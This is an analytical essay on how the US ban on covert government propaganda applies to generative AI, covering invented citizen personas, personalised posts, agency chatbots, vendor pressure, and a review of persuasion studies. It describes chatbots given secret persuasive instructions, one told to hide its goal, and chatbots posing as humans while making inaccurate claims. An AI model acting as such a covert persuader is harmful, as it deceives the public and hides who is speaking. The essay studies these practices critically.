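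The argument from accountability is weaker than it looks, because it depends on someone being able to show that the picture is false. Levy Armstrong could do so because a genuine photograph existed. An invented riot has no genuine photograph to compare with, and it is hard to prove that no baker called Maria lives in Ohio. The argument about labels is better, but it is an objection to labelling the tool more than to disclosure in general. Viewers of the courthouse footage mainly need to know whether the riot took place. A notice reading "this scene is a dramatisation" would tell them, whether the department had used actors or software. Neither the rider nor the 2005 rule requires such a notice.

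### What federal policy asks of agencies

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have led to government-wide guidance on labels. It directed the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise agencies on "labeling and authenticating" the digital content they produce or publish (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on the available techniques and another 180 to write technical guidance. OMB then had 180 days to issue its own guidance, which put its deadline in June 2025. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, at the start of his second term, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

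OMB's current instructions do not require agencies to label the AI content they publish. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires precautions only for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on things like rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that 15 listed uses are high-impact. These include blocking, removing or limiting the reach of protected speech, but not producing the government's own messages. An agency must therefore normally test an AI system and assess its impact if it uses the system to hide citizens' posts, but not if it uses the system to fill the same platform with its own. Even the precautions for high-impact AI do not include labeling, and OMB says the memo creates no rights for the public.

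OMB also told agencies they "should" write their own policies on generative AI within 270 days. The Energy Department approved its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 29 December 2025, the deadline. The department "strongly favors transparency", but its only example of output that must carry an AI label is output with "a legal or binding effect", which a persuasive video does not have.

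The Interior Department went further in February 2026. Under its *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026), official content that AI generated or significantly influenced "should" carry a citation naming the tool and the date. The policy covers employees and contractors, and lets staff generate images, audio and video for communication. Its model wording, which begins "This document was drafted with the assistance of", fits written documents better than short videos. The policy sets no penalty for omitting the citation.

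These policies may do more to expose hidden sources than to label AI. Interior warns staff that their prompts may be open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and Energy says that inputs and outputs may count as federal records. A prompt asking for a letter in the voice of a retired rancher could be as damaging as the memo in which State Department staff boasted of their "white propaganda". Investigators would still have to find the prompt, which could be hard because Interior describes keeping records of AI use as a best practice and allows staff to use personal chatbot accounts for work that involves no sensitive data.

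### State deepfake laws

Many states restrict deceptive deepfakes, especially of candidates shortly before an election, but a state generally cannot enforce such a law against a federal agency. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, states may not regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly consents. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court found no such consent and held that Kentucky could not require federal installations to obtain its air-pollution permits. Whether a state's deepfake law binds its own agencies depends on the law's wording. The federal rider does not limit what a state does with its own money.

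A state might have more success against a private group that broadcast a federal agency's deepfake. This could realistically happen, since private groups already use government videos. In October 2026 the Democratic National Committee alleged in court that MAGA Inc. was airing a video the White House had posted on YouTube a week earlier, according to Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026).

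### The REAL Act and other bills

Foster and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced the most relevant bill in December 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act, would forbid federal officials, including the President, from publishing AI-made or AI-altered content without a clear disclaimer. The disclaimer would have to state that generative AI was used and briefly explain how and with what technology. The bill has no exception for jokes, so Homeland Security's image of alligators in officers' caps would have needed a disclaimer. Personal accounts are exempt only for content unrelated to official duties, so the bill would cover a president's posts about government policy on his own social network.

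The bill's main gap is that it exempts routine drafts and other text-based documents if the agency used software to save effort and staff reviewed the result before publication. Most AI-written text would therefore need no label, although Sessions said that the bill would ensure that "anything released publicly is clearly and consistently labeled". The bill would require labels on Maria, the courthouse footage and the synthetic presenter, but the disclaimer need not name the agency, so the rider and the 2005 rule would still have to deal with hidden sources. An opinion piece that a chatbot wrote in an invented citizen's voice would arguably need no AI label if an official had read it, though publishing it without naming the agency would still be covert propaganda.

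The REAL Act would give GAO more power than the rider does. If the Comptroller General found a violation, the President or the agency head would have to retract the content as far as possible and explain what went wrong. If the agency failed to fix the problem, GAO would issue corrective actions that the agency "shall" carry out within 30 days. That requirement might not survive a challenge based on *Bowsher v. Synar*, the 1986 ruling on the Comptroller General's powers. Officials could also face discipline, but the bill sets no fines and does not mention private lawsuits.

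Two broader bills would affect agencies less directly. Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and John Curtis introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) in June. Its first duties fall on companies that provide generative AI systems, so a government video might carry a label attached by the software. In his office's *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), Warner promised rules against circumventing the labels. The other, a House bill from April, would require a disclosure on audio and visual content that AI had created or substantially modified. Congress Docket's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) shows that it went to two committees the day it was introduced and has had no action since. None of the three bills appears to have passed either chamber, and any not enacted before this Congress ends in early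 January 2027 will lapse.

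## How does the ban apply to personalised messages, fake personas and chatbots?

GAO developed its test using messages with fixed text. Its lawyers could read SBA's editorials, the Medicare scripts or the Thunderclap post, find out who wrote them and identify their intended audience. With generative AI, an agency can send every reader a different message, or let a chatbot answer the public in words no official has seen. Fake citizens online would still clearly break the ban, while a chatbot that openly argues for its agency would not. The law is less settled when the agency's words reach people through a supporter, a private company's chatbot or a chatbot that draws on the agency's website.

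### Invented citizens

Suppose the Interior Department wants to open public land to drilling, and a press officer uses a chatbot to run 300 social media accounts. One is in the name of a retired rancher, another in that of a student who works weekends at a petrol station near the site. The accounts post about football and the weather for a few weeks, then start to praise the plan. None mentions the department.

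The fake rancher is covert propaganda. GAO's *Department of Defense--Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009) applied the term to material that an agency circulates "as the ostensible position of parties outside the agency". The fake rancher fits this description even better than SBA's editorials, which a real newspaper had to agree to print. The Medicare ruling supports the same conclusion, because the narrators in those stories posed as reporters. An episode closer to the fake rancher apparently never reached GAO. A congressional committee alleged that, in the Obama administration's first year, a federal public affairs office employed someone who looked for critical articles online and posted anonymous rebuttals.

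Low spending is a weak defence, even if the campaign took only a few afternoons of one official's time and a chatbot the department already had. GAO's *U.S. Department of Transportation--Violation of Governmentwide Anti-Lobbying Provision* (2017) rejected a similar argument. The Transportation Department's "Smarter Skies" Twitter account had reposted and liked a message from the publisher Steve Forbes urging people to tell Congress to pass an air traffic control bill. The department deleted the repost within about a day but left the like up for a month. It argued that the spending was not substantial, a standard it took from the Justice Department's reading of a separate lobbying statute, but GAO still found a violation. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017), a think tank, suggested that this might be the smallest violation of the Antideficiency Act in history, given a social media manager's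 hourly pay and the fraction of a second it takes to click.

That ruling concerned the ban on lobbying, but the ban on covert propaganda is a condition on the same money, so GAO would almost certainly treat the fake ranchers the same way.

The Forbes ruling may also cover fake accounts that write nothing. If the 300 accounts only liked and reposted what real supporters of drilling had written, the department could argue that every word came from a genuine citizen. But GAO held in 2017 that the Transportation Department had "created agency content" by passing on a message it had not written. By that reasoning, each like from a fake account would be an unattributed message from the department that runs it. GAO would have to extend the ruling to reach that conclusion, because the Transportation Department's account was openly its own.

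Adding "Interior Department project" to each profile probably wouldn't make the campaign legal either. GAO cleared EPA's #DitchtheMyth tweets because the text of each tweet included the agency's account name. Most people who see a post never open the account's profile.

### A different post for every supporter

EPA could rerun its Thunderclap campaign today with a page that asks supporters where they live, what they do and why they care about water. An AI tool could then write each supporter a first-person post, ready to publish with one click, so 980 accounts would carry 980 different texts instead of the same one. An angler in Ohio might get a few sentences about smallmouth bass, and a nurse might get a few about mixing infant formula.

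The 2015 decision does not settle this case, because GAO limited it to the wording on EPA's campaign page. This case involves no such wording, and nobody at EPA has read the angler's post.

EPA's argument that supporters could edit the draft would probably be weaker for personalised posts, because people mostly edit drafts that don't sound like them, and the tool already makes the draft sound like them. But EPA would have a better argument about authorship. The angler supplied the facts and the reason, so the post is more her own than "Clean water is important to me" was. She is closer to the Pentagon's retired officers, who put the department's points in their own words, although EPA's software still writes her sentences.

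Her friends would find it harder to detect EPA's role than the friends of the Thunderclap supporters did. A suspicious reader in 2014 could have searched for the odd sentence about clean water and found hundreds of copies, but a search for a paragraph about bass that appears once would find no others. GAO wrote that the ban "is concerned with the perception" of the people who see the message, so this would probably be a violation if the tool writes only in favour of the rule.

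That condition matters because if the page asked people what they thought of the rule and helped opponents as readily as supporters, EPA would be helping people write, and it would be hard to say that it was circulating its own view under their names. GAO would have to look at the instructions EPA gave the tool, as it looked at the instruction in Armstrong Williams's contract. An instruction to "write a post supporting the proposed rule" would be similar evidence that EPA was circulating its own view, whatever the individual posts said.

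EPA could avoid the problem by having the tool add "Written with EPA's help" to each post. Some supporters would delete the line, but EPA could then fairly claim that they, not the agency, had hidden its role.

The target audience is harder to identify if the tool writes comments on the proposed rule instead of social media posts. Agencies have to invite such comments, and EPA's water rule drew more than a million. A supporter would file the comment with EPA, which knows where the words came from, so EPA could argue that it had deceived nobody. But officials cite the number of favourable comments as evidence of public support. The legislators, judges and reporters who hear that number seem to be the real target audience, and they wouldn't know that the agency wrote many of the comments. The nearest precedent is a health department web page where people could sign a form letter to the President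 in support of health reform. GAO has said that it cleared the page under the lobbying and self-praise rules, but that letter was openly a form letter, while these comments would look independent.

### An agency's own chatbot

The Social Security Administration could put a chatbot on its website, under its own name and seal, that argues for a higher retirement age and answers people's objections one at a time. This is lawful under the ban on covert propaganda, however persuasive the chatbot is, because users can see that the agency is behind the argument.

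Each personalised message has an audience of one person, whereas everyone who saw Medicare's television advertisements saw the same thing, and GAO could review it. The chatbot might tell a 30-year-old that the change would keep the system solvent, and a 61-year-old that it would not affect him. Both statements could be true, but neither person would hear what the other was told, and opponents of the change would have no single text to rebut. The ban does not prohibit any of this, since it has never required a signed message to be balanced.

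The agency would run more risk under the neighbouring rule on lobbying. A user persuaded by the agency's view might ask how she can help, and the chatbot might tell her to call her senators and ask them to vote for a bill before Congress. That is a clear appeal to the public about pending legislation. The agency could say that nobody there had written or approved the sentence, but this defence would probably fail under GAO's approach to web links. EPA objected to that approach because an agency spends money when an employee posts a link, not when somebody else's page changes. That objection would do little to help an agency defend a chatbot, because the agency pays for the answer when the program produces it.

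The agency's role in the chatbot can also become hidden. If the agency supplied the chatbot to a pension company, which put it in its own app under its own brand, users would not know it came from the government, just as viewers did not know the source of the Medicare stories on their local station. If the chatbot offered to turn the conversation into a post for the user's friends, the agency would again be writing first-person messages for supporters.

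### A private chatbot that takes the government's side

The government could influence what a private company's chatbot tells the public by paying the company, attaching conditions to government purchases, or pressuring the company.

Paid recommendations are the simplest case. If the Treasury Department paid the maker of a budgeting chatbot to recommend a new government savings account, and users saw only the company's brand, the department would violate the ban just as the Education Department did with Armstrong Williams. This would be true even if the company thought the account was a good one. The recommendation would be lawful if the chatbot's answer said that the Treasury had paid for it.

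The US government already sets conditions on the AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that ideology, so its idea of neutrality is contested. It applies only to federal purchases. Developers may still build ideological judgements into a model if those are "readily accessible to the end user", for example because the company has published the model's standing instructions. This disclosure rule covers the developer's opinions but does not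 address the government's influence.

The order's requirements became milder as contract terms. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and collect basic documents from vendors. Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of tests with pairs of politically opposed prompts, particularly for chatbots that the public will use. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

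The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's buying, then wrote its own contract clause, with a strict draft in June 2026. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the draft required contractors to "ensure" that a model complied. It listed ways ideology might get into a model, including through the choice of training data and the standing instructions. It also let the government run unannounced tests against benchmarks it did not have to disclose beforehand.

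GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October and covers purchases of chatbots, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA had dropped the wording against partisan or ideological judgements and now asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon issued guidance on applying Trump's principles to AI purchases a few days after the clause took effect.

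These conditions do not by themselves turn private chatbots into covert propaganda. The government is buying tools for its own use, and GAO's standard covers messages that an agency funds or hires someone to deliver on its behalf. But a company that sells similar models to the government and the public might adjust both to protect the contract, and ordinary users would then unknowingly get answers shaped to please the government. The GSA clause, as Will and Wiley describe it, does not call for public statements, and neither did Jonathan Gruber's contracts. GAO would probably reach the same result here as it did on those contracts, though it has never dealt with a contract for one product that changed what another product told the public.

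The outcome would be different if officials had asked for changes to the public version. An email asking a vendor to make its consumer chatbot describe the administration's tariffs more favourably, sent while the contract was up for renewal, would look much more like the instruction in the Williams contract. Outsiders might never learn of such a request. The extra information that OMB's memo lets agencies request includes changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", but the memo doesn't require anyone to tell the public about changes made for the federal government itself.

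The ban is least likely to cover informal pressure without a contract. If an official calls a company to complain about its chatbot's answers, the official spends federal money on the call, but the company decides how to respond. The retired-officers decision suggests that GAO would find no violation. That would change if the official sent the company finished wording to use in its answers, because SBA did the same with its editorials. The rider was not written to address pressure that amounts to a threat, though the Constitution may prohibit it.

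### Web pages that chatbots repeat

Most federal agencies publish web pages, and chatbot companies use web pages to train their models and look up answers. Suppose the Agriculture Department publishes a signed page arguing that crop insurance keeps food prices stable. If a shopper asks a chatbot about the price of bread, it might give her the department's argument without mentioning the department.

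The department has done nothing wrong, because it signed the page. The page is no different from a press release whose contents a reporter repeats without credit. But the chatbot is a new kind of conduit. A newspaper editor or a Thunderclap supporter knew where the words came from and could have told the audience. The company behind the chatbot probably never looked at this page, and the department doesn't know that the shopper asked. In 2005, GAO left open how it would rule if a conduit removed an agency's disclosure.

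An agency could take advantage of this. Its contractor might write 5,000 question-and-answer pages matched to what people ask chatbots, and put the agency's name only in a logo at the top, which a program that reads text will probably skip. The few people who visited the site would see the logo. GAO ruled against EPA's Thunderclap campaign because the message was "specifically designed for transmission through an intermediary". If the agency's emails showed that it had designed the pages to reach people through a chatbot, the target audience would be the chatbot's users, and the logo would not tell them the source, just as the label on the Medicare tapes did not tell television viewers.

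I expect GAO would find a violation on that evidence, though it has never treated software as a conduit, as it has editors and broadcasters. Without such evidence, it could not tell the campaign from a department's ordinary effort to write clear web pages. An agency that wants to be safe can put its name in the sentence, as in "The Agriculture Department estimates that", because a name there is more likely to survive copying than a logo. If the pages sat on a site with an invented owner, such as a fictitious farmers' group, they would be covert propaganda even if no chatbot ever read them.

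### Why these campaigns would be hard to find

The low cost of AI does not excuse an agency that runs a covert campaign, but a campaign run with AI involves far fewer people who might expose it. GAO counted 22 Pentagon staff who took part at various times in the department's work with retired officers, along with a contractor. Any of them could have talked to a reporter, and a court also ordered the release of documents about the work. Only one person would be able to expose the 300 invented citizens.

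Financial records are not much help either. The Pentagon's accountants could not work out what its programme had cost. An auditor looking for a covert campaign run with AI would find some salaries and a software subscription used by much of the department.

GAO also doesn't search for violations. It usually rules after a member of Congress or another official asks it to, and that person must have noticed something. In the Forbes case, GAO relied on the department's lawyers, who spotted the repost the next day, and on the department's inspector general, who found the forgotten "like" a month later. Both the repost and the like were on a public account with a known owner. To detect the fake rancher, someone would have to suspect that he did not exist and then connect him to a federal office.

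Officials' prompts are probably the best evidence left. AI companies hold some of them, and the government has been limiting what those companies may do with them, mainly for good security reasons. According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA's June draft limited contractor staff's access to government data, including employees' prompts, and required contractors to delete the data securely at the end of the contract. The final clause defines a protected category of records that reveal how the government works through its use of AI, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A company bound by such terms would be less likely to notice that a customer was inventing citizens, and more reluctant to report it. OMB does require agencies to let their staff report outputs that break the neutrality principles, but that channel is for complaints about the model, and an official who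 asks for 300 invented ranchers would presumably have no reason to complain.

Large campaigns are hard to review even after someone has found them. GAO could decide the Thunderclap case by reading one short message. With 980 different posts, or a hundred thousand conversations, it would have to read a sample and rely on the instructions used to produce them, which it could do only if the agency had kept those records.

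### A broader definition of propaganda

After the Thunderclap ruling, one legal critic argued that GAO had applied rules made for television to a medium that works differently. Thunderclap encouraged first-person messages and did not allow Twitter usernames in them, so EPA had used the site as intended. The government's own digital advice had pointed agencies to Thunderclap, and the White House had run a first-person campaign on it in 2013. The critic also thought the ruling might be making agencies timid, since in 2016 EPA tweeted only once about a public comment period. The ruling may have had that effect, but GAO cleared signed tweets in the same decision, so agencies had no legal reason to stop posting them.

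The critic's other complaint was that GAO looks only at who wrote a message and ignores its content. GAO cleared the #DitchtheMyth tweets without checking whether EPA's "truths" were true. This overlooks the rules on self-praise and partisan material, which do concern content, but it is right that GAO will let a signed falsehood pass. The proposed remedy is for GAO or Congress to define propaganda by weighing three things together:

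- whether the message hides its source
- whether it is false, exaggerated or misleading
- whether it deliberately and blatantly plays on people's emotions

GAO would also consider how people normally use the medium, and it could ask an agency for the sources behind its factual claims. The critic thinks EPA's Thunderclap message would still have failed, because it appealed to health and family without mentioning that EPA had a rule pending. It might have passed if it had mentioned the rule.

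The proposal dates from Trump's first term, before agencies had chatbots that could write posts for them. Applied to the situations above, it would probably give these results:

| Situation | GAO's present test | The proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citizens | Violation | Violation, because the life stories are false as well as the source |
| A different post for each supporter | Probably a violation if the tool only writes support | Perhaps lawful, if the posts are accurate and mention the rule |
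| The agency's own chatbot | Lawful | Violation if it seriously misleads users or manipulates their emotions |
| A private chatbot | Violation if the agency pays for favourable answers; otherwise probably lawful | Less certain even with payment, if the answers are accurate and calm |
| Pages that chatbots repeat | Lawful if signed; unsettled if designed to lose the name | Violation if the claims are false; unsettled otherwise |

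The main advantage of the three-factor test is that it would cover the agency's own chatbot, which can mislead people one at a time without violating GAO's present test. The drawback is that hiding the source would become only one of the three factors, and AI is very good at producing text that hides its source but does well on the other two. For example, a tool can easily write 980 accurate, even-tempered posts that mention the pending rule. Each would state the case for clean water fairly, but together they would mislead readers about how many people had arrived at that view independently.

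Giving weight to the customs of a medium is also riskier now than it was in the Thunderclap case. If most people come to use software to write their posts, an agency could say that its personalised drafts were normal use of the platform. And GAO would have to decide whether an agency's claims about drilling or vaccines were misleading, usually at the request of a legislator from the other party. GAO could reduce that risk by continuing to treat a hidden source as enough for a violation, and applying the other two factors only to messages that agencies sign.

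## Does telling people the source weaken AI persuasion?

The American ban on covert propaganda allows an agency to be as persuasive as it likes, provided its audience can see who is speaking and discount the message accordingly. Researchers have measured how much AI changes people's views, and how people react to learning that they are dealing with an AI or what it is trying to do. But they have hardly tested the disclosure the ban requires, the name of the government agency.

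### How far AI moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. On average across versions of the experiment, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

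AI-written text also changes people's views without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found this in three experiments with 4,829 people, even on a policy as divisive as an assault weapons ban.

Chatbots can also affect what people think of candidates. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments that David Rand and colleagues ran before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment paired each of 2,306 citizens with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate, and shifted opponents' views more. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

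An agency may care more about what people do than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation of about seven minutes. In the second of two studies, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. The chatbot instructions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so a chatbot could be particularly useful to an agency that wants its supporters to post messages or file comments.

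### Facts, training and accuracy

In the Science experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared several ways of making AI more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (tested on open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
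| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person's views or background | 0.4 |

A government wouldn't need the largest models. Adding the reply-picking method to a small open model raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Using personal information about the person being persuaded added the least. If these results carry over to written posts, a campaign that writes a different post for each supporter gains more from being hard to trace than from tailoring its arguments to the reader.

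The persuasive models worked mostly by making many claims in each conversation. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

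The errors seem to be a by-product, since telling one model to use invented facts did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Rand's team had told its election chatbots to stick to facts, but they still made false claims, more often when they argued for candidates on the right. An agency could therefore tell its chatbot to be truthful, and believe that it was, while the chatbot misled many of the people who used it.

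People are bad at noticing false claims in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims made in the study's conversations and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). This is a problem for any rule that relies on naming the source. A reader who distrusts the Agriculture Department can discount everything its chatbot tells her, but the name won't help her pick out the false claims.

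The same team tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, which suggests that its advantage came from how much information it could deliver.

### How long the effects last

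Most of the effect fades. In the Science experiments, 36% to 42% of the shift from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In a follow-up five to ten months after the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

An agency that wants lasting majority support for a policy would probably have to keep persuading people. A campaign timed for the weeks before a vote, or for the public comment period on a draft rule, would lose much less of its effect.

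### Labels that identify the AI

Telling people that an AI wrote a text does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that effect by about a tenth of a point, well within the range of chance, although nearly 95% of those who saw the label believed it.

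The design has limits. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, and the word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI. With their sample, they could reliably detect a difference of about three points between labels but not a much smaller one. Older participants did react somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

The result also holds for conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Without a label, people moved 12.6 points. When a card before the chat and a banner throughout it identified the content as AI-generated, they moved 13.1 points, a negligible difference. This is probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98%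 said afterwards that they had.

Pretending that the AI is human might make more difference, but the evidence conflicts. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no significant difference when they told some of their 955 participants that a chatbot was a human expert. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) reports that the same chatbot was nearly twice as effective when participants thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. The analysis excluded 87 people who had doubted that it was a person, which may have made the human version look more effective than it was. If the second result holds up, an agency that presents its chatbot as a retired rancher, for example, would make it more persuasive as well as hiding the agency's role.

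Labels affect pictures differently from text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports an experiment with online posts containing images. The label "AI-Generated" modestly reduced belief in a post's main claim, by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary), and the label "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. Either label casts doubt on a picture's value as evidence, so an AI label would probably do more good on footage of a riot that never happened than on a chatbot that argues for a tax.

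### Disclosures of purpose and bias

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. These people moved 6.3 points, about half as far as the others. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and favoured heavier penalties for it, while the AI label alone had no such effect.

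This disclosure tells users much more than the source. Someone who reads that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its aim has more reason to be wary than someone who sees a department's seal, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of disclosing that instruction from the effect of the rest of the card. The researchers framed every conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so people moved by more than 12 points even though the framing pointed to an interested sponsor. However, that sponsor was unnamed and was not a government.

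Disclosure also doesn't seem to deter shoppers much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products. When researchers added a "Sponsored" label and warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% still chose one of them. That was 5.7 percentage points fewer than without the warning, but the difference could have been due to chance.

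The best evidence on political sources comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this warning included a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the other side, and it cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. People who saw it wrote more and argued more.

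That warning is somewhat like the signature of a government the reader voted against. If the comparison holds, naming the department would put the government's opponents on guard but have much less effect on its supporters, who may need the warning just as much. Disclosure also had a drawback in the experiment, because the chatbot was correcting mistakes and the warning made people less willing to give them up.

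### Experiments that named an official source

The closest test of an official signature used vaping awareness advertisements. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 fifty advertisements each, half of them made with AI. Depending on their group, people saw a label reading "Made with AI", one naming the World Health Organization (WHO), one with both, or no label. The labels had no significant overall effect on how effective people thought the advertisements were.

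WHO is an intergovernmental body, not a government. Few of its viewers are likely to suspect it of party politics, and hardly anyone campaigns for teenage vaping. The participants also rated the advertisements rather than reporting whether they had changed their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a message are a poor guide to its effect.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an older experiment in which people liked AI-written vaccine messages less when a label credited an AI than when it credited a human authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A message might therefore be more persuasive when it is signed by an agency people trust. That wouldn't justify leaving the name off, but it suggests that attribution doesn't always work as a warning.

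### How many people would listen?

One weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers recruited people to pay attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

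The assistant with secret instructions raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The secret instructions moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single conversation at the end that openly argued against the user's view, and it moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the proposal, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of voters, and eight weeks of secret persuasion about 1%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

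This does not show that disclosure makes persuasion stronger, because the open conversation was longer and stayed on the subject, and nobody told its participants who was behind it. They could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their views. Users in the secret group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot pushed harder would lose customers, and outsiders could catch it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

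The sceptics' case is strongest for a message slipped into someone else's chatbot, but governments also have their own channels, some of which people have to use. If the Social Security Administration ran a chatbot that argued for a higher retirement age, it could make its argument whenever someone asked when to retire. Even so, many users would leave as soon as they had their answer, while the conversations in the contest with the debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes.

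No one has shown that AI persuasion has decided a real election. The election experiments measured what people said they would do, and Nature Asia notes that it is unclear whether the effects would appear outside the experiments. Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the basic-income study, and David Broockman had earlier reviewed 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. But a small effect can matter when the vote is close, as Velez and colleagues accept. A government that can reach most of the population also needs a much smaller effect per person than a campaign does.

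### What this means for a rule based on signatures

Labelling a chatbot with an agency's name will probably leave much of its effect in place. About half of the effect remained when people read the chatbot's secret instructions, and nearly three quarters remained after the warning about party bias. People learn less from a name than from either of those, because it reveals the agency's purpose only to readers who already know what the agency wants. Most people can guess why Homeland Security is posting about deportations, but they may not realise that a pensions chatbot has instructions to favour one side of a debate in Congress.

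The ban on covert propaganda would still serve accountability even if naming the source never changed anyone's opinion. But the evidence is against relying on it to protect people who talk to a chatbot, especially from false claims. A better rule for chatbots would require an agency to tell users, in a sentence they see before they start, what position it has told the chatbot to argue for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such a statement depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and want it to be binding and open to audit. The disclosure would also make accurate public health advice less persuasive, so it makes most sense where the agency is taking sides on a disputed policy.

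### The missing experiment

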